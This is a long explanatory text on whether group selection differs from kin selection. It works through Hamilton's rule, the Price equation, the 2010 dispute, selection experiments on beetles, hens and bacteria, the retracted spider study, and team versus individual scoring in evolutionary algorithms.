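People in the warlike state are more altruistic than those in the peaceful state but worse off, even before counting the deaths. Altruists' contributions yield a net gain of about 0.0085 per person in the warlike state, while a tolerant person in the peaceful state gains about 0.022 from each peaceful meeting with a typical group. Competition between groups favours traits that help a group win, and in this model winning depends on the number of fighters rather than the welfare of the members.

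Choi and Bowles claim only that such genes, if they exist, could have evolved together with war. They also point out that teaching and experience can override people's hostility to outsiders. Later researchers have tested the hypothesis with archaeological records and laboratory games, and *Null results for the steal-framing effect on out-group aggression* describes the evidence as mixed.

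## Is group selection different from kin selection?

Hamilton's rule gives the same results as models of trait groups and splitting groups, though it has no term for competition between groups. Biologists still disagree about whether this makes group selection and kin selection the same thing, partly because they are arguing about three questions at once: whether the two calculations agree, whether they represent the same causes, and what happens in real populations.

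### Hamilton's rule in the two groups

According to Hamilton's rule, altruism spreads if Rb > c. In Wilson's two groups of 100, b is 5 and c is 1, so only relatedness, R, is left to calculate. R measures how much more likely an actor's partners are to carry its gene than random members of the population are. With only two types, R is the share of altruists among an altruist's neighbours minus their share among a selfish member's neighbours.

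1. Twenty altruists live in group 1, where 19 of their 99 neighbours are altruists, and 80 live in group 2, where 79 are. On average, 67.7% of an altruist's neighbours are altruists.
2. Eighty selfish members live in group 1, where 20 of their 99 neighbours are altruists, and 20 live in group 2, where 80 are. On average, 32.3% of a selfish member's neighbours are altruists.
3. The difference is 35/99, so R is about 0.354.

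Rb − c is therefore 0.768, which is how many more offspring an altruist has than a selfish member, on average across both groups. Multiplying this by the variance of the trait, 0.25, gives 0.192, which equals the sum of the Price equation's two parts.

| | Against altruism | For altruism | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilevel selection | −0.168 (within groups) | +0.360 (between groups) | 0.192 |
| Kin selection | −0.250 (cost of helping) | +0.442 (benefit × relatedness) | 0.192 |

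The sums have to agree because both methods divide up the same quantity, Cov(w, z), the covariance between an individual's number of offspring and its type. The Price equation divides it by groups. *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule* gives the other derivation, which starts by fitting an equation for offspring:

w = α − cz + bz′ + e

This is the equation of the neighbour approach, with z′ for the average type of an individual's neighbours. The constant and the error drop out as they do in contextual analysis, so Cov(w, z) is −cVar(z) + bCov(z′, z). If R is defined as Cov(z′, z)/Var(z), the result is:

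w̄Δz̄ = (Rb − c)Var(z)

Wilson's condition for trait groups, f_d > f_r(1 − NF), is also Hamilton's rule in different symbols. An altruist's effect on itself, f_d, is −c, and its effect on each neighbour, f_r, is b/(N − 1). Substituting these gives Rb > c, where R = (NF − 1)/(N − 1). In the two groups NF is 36 and N is 100, so R is again 35/99.

Birch and Okasha (2015), in *Kin Selection and Its Critics*, report that most researchers in the field accept this formal equivalence, but add that the Price equation needs groups that don't overlap, whereas Hamilton's rule also works if every animal has a slightly different set of neighbours.

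### Kin selection in the splitting model

Traulsen and Nowak doubted that kin selection theory could produce their result for splitting groups. Its usual methods test whether a common behaviour can resist rare mutants, which doesn't determine what happens in a finite population. Lehmann, Keller, West and colleagues (2007), in *Group selection and kin selection: Two concepts but one process*, set out to derive the result using a version of the theory for finite populations. They kept Traulsen and Nowak's assumptions and considered the same two stages.

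1. Within a group, only the effect of helping on the helper's own fitness matters. This effect is negative, so selection opposes helping.
2. Splits and migrations are so rare that by the time one happens, everyone in a group descends from a single ancestor. When groups compete, R between their members is therefore 1, and the benefit to the group counts in full.

Adding the two effects gave exactly Traulsen and Nowak's condition, including the term for migration.

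R equals 1 only because splits are so rare. Lehmann and colleagues also analysed a model in which all adults die each generation, groups produce new groups in proportion to their fertility, and a fraction λ of individuals migrates. With m groups of n members, R is about 1 − (n − 1)(1/m + 2λ), and helping spreads if b/c > 1 + n/m + 2nλ. With 1,000 groups of ten and one migrant per thousand individuals, R is about 0.97, and the benefit must exceed the cost by about 3% for helping to spread. The condition has the same form as Traulsen and Nowak's, except that 2nλ replaces λ/q as the number of migrants.

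Lehmann and colleagues concluded that both models describe kin selection. In their view, kin selection operates whenever individuals interact with others who share a more recent ancestor with them than random members of the population do. This is true of any group whose members mostly stay where they were born (limited dispersal). They wrote that calling group selection a different mechanism "will only bring confusion".

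The derivation proves that kin selection theory can produce the result, but the conclusion that there is only one process also depends on this broad definition. Groups still split and disappear as wholes in the rederived model. Lehmann and colleagues use this to explain why helping does so well, because when whole groups compete at random, relatives in the same group don't compete with each other for places. If individuals compete locally instead, the extra competition between relatives can cancel some or all of the benefit of helping.

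### The dispute of 2010

In August 2010, Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson attacked kin selection theory in *Nature*, claiming that Hamilton's rule "almost never holds". The following March, *Nature* published a reply signed by 137 researchers, who accused the three of misunderstanding evolutionary theory and misrepresenting the evidence. Andy Gardner, Stuart West and Geoff Wild also replied that the rule needs no restrictive assumptions.

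Birch and Okasha argue that both sides were right because they meant different things by b and c. Nowak and his co-authors used them for fixed payoffs in a model, while Gardner and his co-authors used them for regression coefficients, the average effects found by fitting an equation to a population.

The difference matters when the benefits of helping don't add up. Suppose that individuals meet in pairs with a relatedness of 1/4. A helper gives up one offspring so that its partner has two more, but if both help, each has one further offspring. With b = 2 and c = 1, Rb is 0.5, which is less than c, so under the rule with fixed payoffs helping should always decline. But if a share p of the population helps, a helper's partner also helps with probability 0.25 + 0.75p. On average, a helper therefore has −1 + 0.5 + (0.25 + 0.75p) more offspring than a non-helper, which is positive when more than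 a third of the population helps.

The regression version gives the right answer at every frequency, but only because its cost and benefit change:

| Share that helps | Cost c | Benefit b | Rb | Helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.74 | 2.26 | 0.57 | declines |
| 33% | 0.60 | 2.40 | 0.60 | stays the same |
| 90% | 0.26 | 2.74 | 0.69 | spreads |

Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson replied in 2011 that this version of Hamilton's rule explains nothing, because its costs (c) and benefits (b) depend on the whole population and are no longer properties of the behaviour. Birch and Okasha agree that it predicts less than it seems to. Someone who measured b and c when 10% of the population helped couldn't use them to predict what would happen at 90%. In some models, raising relatedness also raises the cost relative to the benefit, which makes cooperation less likely. But Birch and Okasha argue that a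 principle can still explain something by showing what different models have in common.

They also point out that neither side was discussing the version that kin selection theorists use most. This version approximates the regression coefficients, and it works for non-additive payoffs as long as selection is weak and genes have additive effects.

The claim that kin selection and multilevel selection are equivalent concerns the regression version of Hamilton's rule. In 2012, Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues argued that multilevel selection is more general, but they compared the Price equation with the version for fixed payoffs, which fails in cases like the example of pairs. Their argument therefore doesn't refute the claim of equivalence.

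### One rule or many?

Van Veelen (2018), in *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?*, showed that Hamilton's rule can't fail if b and c are regression coefficients, but can fail if they are counterfactual effects, meaning the difference it would make to each individual's fitness if the actor behaved otherwise.

Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, argues that always being correct isn't enough to recommend the regression version, because even simpler rules are always correct. One such rule ignores neighbours and fits offspring to an individual's own type alone. In the two groups of 100, it gives altruism an effect of 0.768 extra offspring and correctly implies that altruism will spread. But it doesn't show that altruists lose by helping and gain only because they have more helpful neighbours, so nobody uses it for social behaviour. Van Veelen argues that Hamilton's rule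 has the same flaw when the effect of helping depends on whether the partner helps too.

His solution is to add a term for each kind of effect. If both partners gain a further d when both help, the rule becomes:

Rb + [R + (1 − R)p]d > c

In the example of pairs, b, c and d stay at 2, 1 and 1 whatever share of the population helps. David Queller proposed this rule in 1985, and it reduces to Hamilton's rule if d is zero. Van Veelen derived it from a more general equation that also allows for other effects, such as help whose value rises and then falls as the amount of help increases.

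Researchers would choose between these rules by testing which terms they need to fit their data. One sign of a missing term is that the coefficients change with the composition of the population. Van Veelen simulated 27,500 parents whose number of offspring rose with the square of a trait, with no linear term. Fitting a straight line gave a linear effect of 0.98, yet the resulting equation still gave the exact change in the average trait.

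He concludes that the question of whether Hamilton's rule holds is ill-posed, and that biologists should instead ask which version fits which behaviour. In his published replies to reviewers, he adds that all 12 studies in a 2014 review of tests of the rule mistakenly treated the regression version as something data could refute.

One reviewer saw the paper as a possible step towards reconciliation but doubted that field researchers could estimate so many parameters. They rarely estimate even b and c, and more often test whether cooperation increases with relatedness across species. Van Veelen accepted that such comparisons may not be much affected. Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, praises the method for using parameters that describe the interaction, but notes that it can't predict the outcome of selection because, like the older regression method, it starts from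 a change that has already happened. Allen criticised inclusive fitness theory in a 2013 paper with Nowak and E. O. Wilson.

In *The science of sacrifice* (University of Amsterdam, 2025), van Veelen says his result closes the debate. The result shows that the two sides in 2010 were not contradicting each other about the mathematics, but it leaves open which theory is more useful and which one describes the causes.

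### Is kin selection more useful?

In 2008, West, Ashleigh Griffin and Gardner accepted that the two theories were mathematically equivalent but argued that biologists should use kin selection. They found its models easier to build, test and apply to particular species, and thought talk of group selection had caused confusion and wasted effort. Kin selection models can easily include animals of different ages or castes, whose offspring contribute differently to later generations. Birch and Okasha reply that kin selection theory has received more attention, so its record doesn't rule out multilevel models doing as well.

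A stronger argument for kin selection is that it identifies something an individual might seem designed to maximise, which Hamilton called inclusive fitness. This counts an individual's offspring, except those it owes to its neighbours' help, and adds its own effects on its neighbours' offspring, weighted by relatedness. Because inclusive fitness depends on what the individual does, a biologist can predict behaviour by asking what an animal should do to increase it. The parallel for group selection would be groups that maximise group fitness, and some theorists think this makes sense only for groups of clones. However, Alan Grafen's proofs that evolution leads individuals to maximise inclusive fitness assume that costs and benefits are additive.

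*Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (Wild and West, 2026) defends inclusive fitness against a different group of critics, Lutz Fromhage and colleagues. They argue that a termite queen can't breed without workers, so leaving out the offspring she produces with others' help would reduce her inclusive fitness to zero. Wild and West answer that one should leave out only the effects of neighbours that behave differently from the population average. A queen who swapped roles with a worker would lose f offspring of her own and gain the equivalent of Rf through the worker, where R is her relatedness to the worker, so she does better as queen unless the two are clones.

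Fromhage and colleagues' alternative, folk inclusive fitness, includes all of an individual's own offspring. Wild and West object that this counts help twice. Among full siblings, an altruist would be credited with b/2 for the help it gives and b/2 for the help it receives, so altruism would seem to spread whenever the benefit b exceeds the cost c, when it actually spreads only if b/2 exceeds c. Fromhage and colleagues correct for this by asking what would change if only the actor behaved differently, but in Wild and West's examples this correction leads back to inclusive fitness.

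Wild and West's paper has another way of handling partners who gain more by helping each other, though it doesn't discuss van Veelen's proposal. Apart from an adjustment for local competition, it splits the extra gain d equally between the cost and the benefit. In the example of pairs, this gives c = 0.5 and b = 2.5, which are the regression values when half the population helps. Their rule predicts whether helpers will outnumber non-helpers in the long run under weak selection. Unlike van Veelen's version, it doesn't show that helping declines when fewer than a third of the population helps.

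### Which description fits the causes?

Defenders of group selection as a distinct cause can accept all of this algebra. D. S. Wilson argues that only the difference in output between his two groups can explain why altruism spreads. Nowak lists group selection separately from kin selection among the mechanisms that produce cooperation.

But an equation that divides a change correctly may not identify its causes, as the tall animals showed for the Price equation. The same applies to Hamilton's rule, because regression coefficients don't always measure effects. Birch and Okasha therefore suggest choosing the theory that better fits how individuals affect one another. They use two examples:

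- Some genes get into more than half of an animal's eggs or sperm but harm the animal. Selection among genes favours them while selection among animals opposes them, so a multilevel description is the natural one.
- Two animals meet once, cooperate or defect, and separate. One can call each pair a group, but the pair disappears when the encounter ends, and relatedness already explains why cooperators tend to meet cooperators.

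By this standard, multilevel selection suits Traulsen and Nowak's model, where groups have lasting boundaries and replace one another. The case for it is weaker in Wilson's two groups, where an individual's fitness depends only on its own type and the share of altruists among its neighbours. Altruism would spread just as fast if the population had overlapping neighbourhoods with the same relatedness instead of two groups. Birch and Okasha admit that their examples rely on intuition and don't amount to a general method.

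Most recent work accepts that kin selection and group selection are equivalent only with qualifications. *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) reviewed 94 studies of models, 68 of which discussed whether the two theories are equivalent.

| Position | Studies |
|---|---|
| It depends on the case or formulation | 39 |
| Mathematically equivalent, but different as explanations | 14 |
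| Equivalent, without this qualification | 12 |
| Not equivalent | 3 |

The counts are only a rough guide to opinion. One author classified all the studies, and the search required "group selection", "multilevel selection" or "altruism" in the title or keywords, so it could have missed papers that mentioned only kin selection. Textbooks often present kin selection as an alternative to multilevel selection. *Multilevel Selection in the Margins*, a review of nine undergraduate biology textbooks, criticises this practice.

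### What only observation can show

The calculation for the two groups shows that altruists live together, but not why. They might be relatives, they might have a gene that makes its carriers recognise and help each other, or, if they are bacteria, they might have passed genes to their neighbours. Hamilton's rule covers all these cases, and *The inclusive fitness controversy* says the regression version of the rule covers natural selection even when relatedness is zero. Lehmann and colleagues define kin selection as requiring recent shared ancestry. If altruists lived together for another reason, groups with more of them could still do better, but calling the process kin selection would be misleading.

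Shared ancestry is the most common reason that social partners are genetically alike. Birch and Okasha report that altruism in microbes, insects and vertebrates is directed mainly at relatives, as kin selection theory predicts. This is good evidence that relatedness matters, but it isn't evidence against multilevel selection, because groups of relatives also differ from one another in their share of altruists.

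The 2010 dispute was also about how insect colonies with non-breeding workers evolved. E. O. Wilson and Bert Hölldobler had argued that ecological conditions, more than high relatedness, led to such colonies. Evidence that ecology mattered wouldn't refute Hamilton's rule, because food, predators and nest sites affect b and c in the rule. To test their claim, biologists need to know how closely related colony members were when workers first stopped breeding, and whether similar species with equally close relatives did not evolve workers under different conditions.

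## What happened when experimenters selected whole groups of organisms?

Selection between groups has a lasting effect only if groups pass their differences on to new groups. Algebra can divide up a change that selection has already produced, but it can't show whether this inheritance occurs in real groups. Biologists began to test for it in the 1970s by breeding from whole populations, and later from whole cages and cultures, instead of from the best individuals.

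### Flour beetles

Michael Wade selected among whole populations of flour beetles, which complete their life cycle in a container of flour. In one set, he bred from the populations that had produced the most adults, and in another, from those that had produced the fewest. After nine rounds, the populations selected for large size averaged 178 adults and those selected for small size averaged 20, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*.

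Wade also kept populations in which individual beetles competed but he didn't select between populations. Their numbers fell, so selection among individuals was working against large populations. Cannibalism is one likely reason. Flour beetles eat eggs and pupae, which feeds the cannibal and removes its offspring's competitors but leaves its population with fewer adults.

The line selected for small populations shows that group selection need not benefit the group. It favours whatever makes a group more likely to found new ones, and in this experiment Wade chose that criterion.

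### Why the best layer can lower a cage's output

A breeder who wants more eggs would normally breed from the hens that lay the most. This can backfire when hens share a cage, because a hen may lay more by taking food from her cage-mates or injuring them. Suppose hens live in cages of twelve, and a peaceful hen with peaceful cage-mates lays 200 eggs a year. An aggressive hen lays 20 more but makes each of her eleven cage-mates lay 5 fewer.

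| Aggressive hens in the cage | Eggs per peaceful hen | Eggs per aggressive hen | Total for the cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | – | 2,400 |
| 1 | 195 | 220 | 2,365 |
| 6 | 170 | 195 | 2,190 |
| 12 | – | 165 | 1,980 |

In every mixed cage, an aggressive hen lays 25 more eggs than a peaceful one, so a breeder who picks the best layers picks aggressive hens. Once all the hens are aggressive, each lays 35 fewer eggs than a peaceful hen did at the start. A breeder who compares cage totals favours peaceful hens instead, because each aggressive hen lowers the total by 35 eggs.

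*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes a breeding programme that began in 1982 with White Leghorn hens. Each shared cage held the daughters of one cock, and Muir kept or rejected each family as a whole.

| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
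| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the gain in eggs came from hens living longer. At the old laying rate, a hen would have laid about 181 eggs in 348 days, which accounts for 90 of the 146 extra eggs. Survival made most of its improvement by the third generation, which was surprisingly fast to Muir, while the laying rate kept rising by 4% per generation.

By generation 6, the selected hens died no more often in shared cages than unselected hens did in individual cages (9.1%). Muir concluded that farmers might no longer need to trim these hens' beaks to limit pecking injuries. The comparison included no unselected hens in shared cages that year, so better conditions may explain part of the fall in deaths. But conditions would have had to improve a great deal to reduce the death rate in shared cages to that of hens living alone.

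The lack of a suitable control is a bigger problem in a recent attempt to breed cereals by selecting groups of plants. *Group Selection has the Potential to Increase Yield and Resource Use Efficiency* compares the selected plants with conventional varieties and with their own first generation. The researchers had no unselected line from the same starting material, so they couldn't rule out other genetic effects, such as the extra vigour of hybrids. They recommend that future studies also propagate groups chosen at random.

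### Producers that lose in every culture

Muir's rule removed selection within cages, because a hen that laid more eggs than her cage-mates was no more likely than they were to be chosen for breeding. In *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009) let competition within groups continue. They engineered two strains of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Producers release a molecule that switches on resistance to an antibiotic in any cell it enters. Nonproducers respond to the molecule but don't make it. The only other difference is that producers carry a fluorescent marker, which makes them easy to count.

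The team mixed the strains in ten proportions, from about 10% to 95% producers, and grew each mixture with the antibiotic for 12 to 13 hours. Nonproducers multiplied faster in every mixture, but mixtures with more producers grew larger. Across 19 trials, the producers' overall share of the ten pooled mixtures rose by an average of 10.5 percentage points. The same reversal occurs in Wilson's example of two groups of 100, where the groups also differed from the start.

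To test whether chance could create such differences, Chuang and colleagues diluted a mixture so strongly that each of 288 wells received a few cells at most. With an average of one cell per well, for example, 37% of wells stay empty, and 58% of the rest start from a single cell and so contain only one strain. When few enough cells founded each group, the producers' overall share rose. The team then started with 10% producers, pooling the cells and diluting them again after each round. After several rounds, producers made up more than 95% of the population.

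Random founding helped these bacteria because each founder had many descendants before the cells were exposed to the antibiotic, so most of the cells around a producer came from the same founder and were producers too. It didn't help strong altruists in Wilson's model, where groups last one generation.

The result also depends on when the experimenters stop. Once the faster cultures have used up their food, the slower ones catch up until all are a similar size, but producers have still lost ground within each group. When de Vargas Roditi and colleagues simulated a system like this for 48 hours, producers lost overall at any level of relatedness.

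The same limit appears with a natural public good. Some *Pseudomonas putida* bacteria release an iron-gathering molecule that helps nearby cells grow when iron is scarce. *Interactions mediated by a public good transiently increase cooperativity* found that the producers' overall share rises only temporarily, because the benefit disappears once iron no longer limits growth.

The benefit lasts longer in the swarming bacteria that de Vargas Roditi and colleagues studied. Cooperators secrete a lubricant that lets the colony spread to fresh food, so cooperative colonies grow faster and end up larger. Starting from half the population, cooperators still became more common only if relatedness was above 0.53. They replaced the non-cooperators completely only if it was above 0.84, because colonies with half cooperators already grew about as well as colonies with more. Random dilution would produce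 relatedness that high only with an average of 0.65 founders per colony, which would leave about half the sites empty.

These figures are for an engineered strain that makes the lubricant all the time. Wild bacteria make it only when they have carbon to spare, so they lose much less fitness by making it, and cooperation can spread under a far wider range of conditions. In nature, large benefits to the group may therefore matter less than ways of providing them that take little fitness from the individual.

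### When a group needs its cheats

The bacterial cultures in Chuang and colleagues' experiment didn't produce new cultures of their own, because the team pooled all the cells after each round. In *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014) selected groups for their ability to make new groups. They used *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, in which mutants that produce a glue form a mat on the surface of the broth, where there is more oxygen. Cheating mutants stop making the glue but still benefit from the mat, which collapses if they become too common.

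Cheats can also let a mat reproduce, if they leave it and some of their descendants start making glue again. The team built a life cycle around this.

1. A mat grows from a single glue-making type for six days. It has to stay intact and produce some cheats.
2. The researchers move the cheats to fresh broth for three days, during which some of their descendants have to mutate back to making glue.
3. One colony of the most common glue-making type founds the next mat.

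In a first trial, all 120 lines had failed by the sixth cycle, usually because the mat had produced too few cheats by the sixth day. The team then divided 120 new lines into 15 populations of eight. Whenever a line failed, they replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen surviving line from the same population. After ten cycles and 140 days, all 15 populations still had working lines.

The evolved lines left significantly more new mats than their ancestors did when they competed with a marked strain, but their mats contained fewer cells. Hammerschmidt and colleagues interpret this as group fitness separating from cell fitness. But they measured cell fitness by counting all the cells in a mat, and a smaller count doesn't show that one type of cell was losing to another within it. The clearest result is that the lines got better at reproducing without their cells growing faster.

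Much of the improvement came from switching between the two types earlier and more reliably. In the most successful line, a mutation raised the general mutation rate and made a run of seven identical DNA letters in one gene unstable. Gaining an extra letter turned the glue off, and losing it turned the glue back on. When the researchers reversed the mutation that had raised the mutation rate, the line switched more slowly and less reliably. The switch arose in a single line and spread to all eight in its population, as expected if selection acted between lines.

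As a comparison, the team founded new mats directly from glue-making cells and discarded the cheats. The switch did not evolve, and group and cell fitness did not separate. Cheats harm the mat they live in, but in the first life cycle the mat can't have offspring without them. The result would be surprising if cheats were only a threat, since removing them should then help the group.

Selection between lines also depends on keeping the lines separate. Rose, Hammerschmidt and colleagues later compared lines that never mixed with lines whose cells competed during the phase between mats. Mixing favoured fast-growing cells, and the traits that helped groups reproduce declined.

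### Selecting communities

Experimenters can also select groups that contain many species. William Swenson and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2000. Researchers grow plants in soils with different microbes, choose the soils in which the plants do best, and use microbes from those soils to inoculate the soil for the next plants. The plants' genes stay the same from round to round, so any inherited improvement must come from the microbes. Swenson's team obtained soils that supported more plant growth and, in another experiment, aquatic communities that produced a chosen pH.

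Marín, Clark and colleagues, in *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review*, cite more recent successes. In 2021, Ulrich Mueller and colleagues used the method to select microbes that helped plants tolerate salt, and in 2022 Samuel Jacquiod and colleagues selected microbes that made leaves greener.

Such a response can come from evolution within each species of microbe or from a change in the mixture of species. In either case, the community as a whole has passed on its effect on the plant. But a healthier plant isn't evidence that any microbe gave up growth to benefit the others, so we learn little about altruism from these experiments.

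### Relatives in the same cage

Most of the groups in these experiments consisted of relatives. Muir's hens shared a father, and the bacterial groups often grew from one or a few cells. Craig and Muir (1996) describe the line as selected on "kin's group performance" in a companion study of the hens' behaviour. Kin selection can therefore explain the results. Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2010) used similar bacteria to study Hamilton's rule directly in *Cooperation and Hamilton's rule in a simple synthetic microbial system*.

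This reading is legitimate, but housing relatives together wouldn't always have been enough for peacefulness to spread. In the example of twelve hens, a peaceful hen gives up 20 eggs and saves her cage-mates 55. If each hen had daughters in proportion to the eggs she laid, peacefulness would spread only if relatedness was above 20/55, or 0.36. Full sisters (1/2) meet this condition, but half-sisters (1/4) don't.

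If the breeder keeps or rejects whole cages, a hen's chance of having daughters depends on the cage's total, which a peaceful hen raises by 35 eggs. She benefits as much as her cage-mates do, so peacefulness can spread among half-sisters too. Selecting whole cages therefore changes the costs and benefits in Hamilton's rule. Housing relatives together strengthens the effect by making the cages differ more than they would by chance.

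### Does nature select groups?

The experiments show that groups can differ in ways their successors inherit, and that selection can act on these differences within a few generations. Marín and colleagues, including Wade, report that several dozen experiments like Wade's always found a rapid response. Experiments that failed are less likely to have been published, so "always" may overstate the result. A response to artificial selection also doesn't show that nature selects groups, because the experimenter decides where a group ends, how long it lasts and which groups found the next ones, and can prevent the migration that Maynard Smith expected to undermine group selection.

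Evidence that nature selects groups has to come from the field. In *Site-specific group selection drives locally adapted group compositions*, Pruitt and Goodnight (2014) claimed to have found such evidence in *Anelosimus studiosus*, a spider whose colonies contain aggressive and docile females. The share of aggressive females rose with colony size where food was plentiful and fell with colony size where it was scarce. The researchers set up colonies with different mixtures in the wild and reported that those with the wrong mixture for their site tended to die out, and that two generations later the survivors resembled the natural colonies there. The University of Vermont, where Goodnight worked, presented this as the first experimental evidence that group selection can shape collective traits in wild populations.

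Two replies appeared in *Nature* in 2015. In *Questioning evidence of group selection in spiders*, Grinsted, Bilde and Gilbert called the data unreliable and argued that selection on individuals could explain them equally well. *Group selection versus group adaptation* accepted for the sake of argument that a colony's mixture affects its success, but denied that this shows an adaptation of the colony, a distinction Williams had already drawn.

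*Nature* now lists the spider paper as retracted, so its data no longer count as evidence for group selection. The Scientist's *Top Spider Biologist's Research Under Fire* describes allegations of data fraud in several of Pruitt's publications. Pruitt left McMaster University under a settlement in July 2022. At that time, the university had not released the results of its investigation.

The case for group selection in nature has always rested on more than this one study. Marín and colleagues found 280 studies that they count as empirical support for multilevel selection, 100 of them from the field. However, they counted a study as support if it measured selection at more than one level, whether or not selection between groups was stronger. They also left out 166 empirical papers that called group selection only a possible explanation. The total therefore shows how widely biologists have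 used the idea, but not how often group selection prevails.

The most informative field studies in the review use contextual analysis to separate individual from group effects. Marín and colleagues compared 19 of them, covering organisms from plants and water striders to chipmunks and humans. In some, selection between groups opposed selection on individuals and was stronger, while in others the two favoured the same trait. The review lists ten studies in which selection on individuals was stronger. Because researchers in most such studies observe groups without altering them, a difference in food or shelter could affect both a group's average trait and its members' success. Excluding that explanation would require moving individuals between groups or changing the groups' composition, as researchers claimed to have done in the retracted spider study.

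## Should an evolutionary algorithm score individuals, teams or the whole population?

Muir kept or rejected whole families of hens instead of breeding from the individual hens that laid the most. The designer of an evolutionary algorithm can similarly score individuals or teams, but can also mix the two scores in any proportion or give every agent the result of the whole population. The public goods game shows what each option favours, and experiments with simulated robots show what happens when agents also have to evolve the skills to cooperate.

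### What each score favours

Suppose a large population plays the public goods game in random teams of n. Each agent either always contributes or never does, and the algorithm copies individual agents, making more copies of those with higher scores. As in randomly formed trait groups, both types get the same help from teammates on average, so their average scores differ only because of their own contributions.

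- Own payoff: the contributor's edge is c(r/n − 1), which is negative in a social dilemma.
- Team average: each contribution adds c(r − 1) to the team's total, so the contributor's edge is c(r − 1)/n, which is positive.

The designer can also combine the two by setting fitness to (1 − τ) × own payoff + τ × team average, where the weight τ lies between 0 and 1. The contributor's edge is then:

c[(1 − τ)(r/n − 1) + τ(r − 1)/n]

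Multiplying by n/c and collecting the terms with τ shows that this is positive if τ(n − 1) > n − r. Contributing therefore spreads if:

τ > (n − r)/(n − 1)

With five players, a pool multiplied by 3 and a contribution of 1, the threshold is 0.5.

| Weight on the team average (τ) | Contributor's edge in the population | Free-rider's lead over a contributor in its own team |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 1 |
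| 0.25 | −0.2 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | +0.2 | 0.25 |
| 1 | +0.4 | 0 |

The last column is (1 − τ)c, because teammates share the same team average and differ only in whether they contributed. When τ is between 0.5 and 1, contributors score less than free-riders in every mixed team but still spread. Contributing is still strong altruism in terms of payoffs. In terms of fitness, at τ = 0.75 the contributor gains 0.2 and each teammate gains 0.45, so contributing is only weak altruism, the kind that can spread in random teams.

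The threshold can also be read as a version of Hamilton's rule. An agent's mixed score gives its own payoff a weight of 1 − τ + τ/n and each teammate's payoff a weight of τ/n. At τ = 0.5 in a team of five, these weights are 0.6 and 0.1, so a teammate's payoff counts one-sixth as much as the agent's own. A contribution lowers the agent's own payoff by 0.4 and raises its teammates' combined payoff by 2.4. One-sixth of 2.4 is 0.4, so the gain exactly offsets the loss. The one-sixth weighting takes the place of relatedness in Hamilton's rule, although the teammates are unrelated.

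The calculation leaves out agents that react to one another. *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection* describes simulations with selection both within and between groups. When agents could use only unconditional strategies, cooperation emerged only if individual selection was weak. When their contributions could depend on what others did, the average contribution fell from 0.5 to below 0.1 in the first 20 generations, then recovered to about 0.8. Agents that can withhold cooperation from free-riders may therefore evolve to cooperate even when the weight is below the threshold.

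### Why a population-wide score selects nothing

If every agent receives the whole population's average payoff, all agents have the same fitness. The algorithm then chooses parents at random, and the share of contributors changes only by chance, no matter how much the population would gain from having more of them.

This is the limit of team scoring as the team grows to include everyone. In a population of N agents, a contributor has slightly fewer contributing teammates than a free-rider, because it can't be its own teammate. The difference is (n − 1)/(N − 1) on average. The contributor's edge under team scoring is therefore:

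[c(r − 1)/n] × (N − n)/(N − 1)

With 100 agents in teams of five, the edge is 0.38 instead of 0.4. With ten agents in two teams it is 0.22, and with five agents in one team it is zero, because there is no other team to compare scores with.

A population-wide score can work if the designer evolves several populations and copies the more successful ones whole. Each population is then a large team, but comparing them takes a lot of computation. With 100 populations of 100 agents, the designer has to run 10,000 agents to get 100 scores.

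Evolving whole populations can be worth the extra computation. Miconi, in *When Evolving Populations Is Better than Coevolving Individuals*, used a genetic algorithm that evaluated, selected and recombined whole populations. On a task called the blind mice problem, it found a solution more efficiently than cooperative coevolution, which evolves a separate population of candidates for each place in the team. Its advantage grew with the number of agents. Miconi attributes this advantage to the fragility of coevolution's evaluations, which depend on how a candidate does with particular partners. The result is for one problem, but the explanation applies to any algorithm that scores a member by its team.

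### Why team scoring weakens in large teams

Under team scoring, a contributor's edge of c(r − 1)/n shrinks as the team grows, and teammates add noise. If half the population contributes, the number of contributors among an agent's n − 1 teammates has a standard deviation of √(n − 1)/2. Each contributing teammate changes the agent's score by as much as the agent's own contribution does, so the standard deviation of the noise is √(n − 1)/2 times the edge.

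The table shows the effect when the pool is multiplied by 3 and each contribution is 1. The fourth column gives the chance that a random contributor outscores a random free-rider from another team, counting a tie as half a win.

| Team size | Contributor's edge | Noise from teammates | Chance of outscoring a free-rider | Threshold for τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 75% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 68% | 0.78 |
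| 50 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 58% | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 56% | 0.98 |

If the algorithm copies agents in proportion to their team's average, a contributor leaves 50% more copies than a free-rider in teams of five, but only 4% more in teams of 50. In a small population, chance can easily outweigh a 4% advantage.

Individual scoring has the opposite problem. It distinguishes free-riders from contributors more clearly as teams grow, but it rewards the free-riders. In teams of 50, a free-rider's own payoff averages 0.94 more than a contributor's, while the noise from teammates is only 0.21.

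Under team scoring, testing each agent in several random teams, with different teammates each time, reduces the noise relative to the edge. Bringing the noise down to the size of the edge takes about (n − 1)/4 tests per agent, which is one in a team of five, 12 in a team of 50 and 25 in a team of 100. Retesting the same team averages out luck in the environment, but a free-rider with good teammates still benefits from them. Making contributions more productive doesn't reduce this relative noise, because a larger r increases the noise and the edge by the same factor.

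Averaging over many teams also takes time, during which the agents may change. *EVOCHAMBER* (2026) describes a system that draws teams from a pool of agents with different histories and gives the members of each team a shared reward. The system estimates an agent's competence by averaging its results, with more weight on recent ones because the agent's experience and teammates keep changing. Giving older results less weight makes the estimate noisier. Other methods try to estimate each member's part in the team's score.

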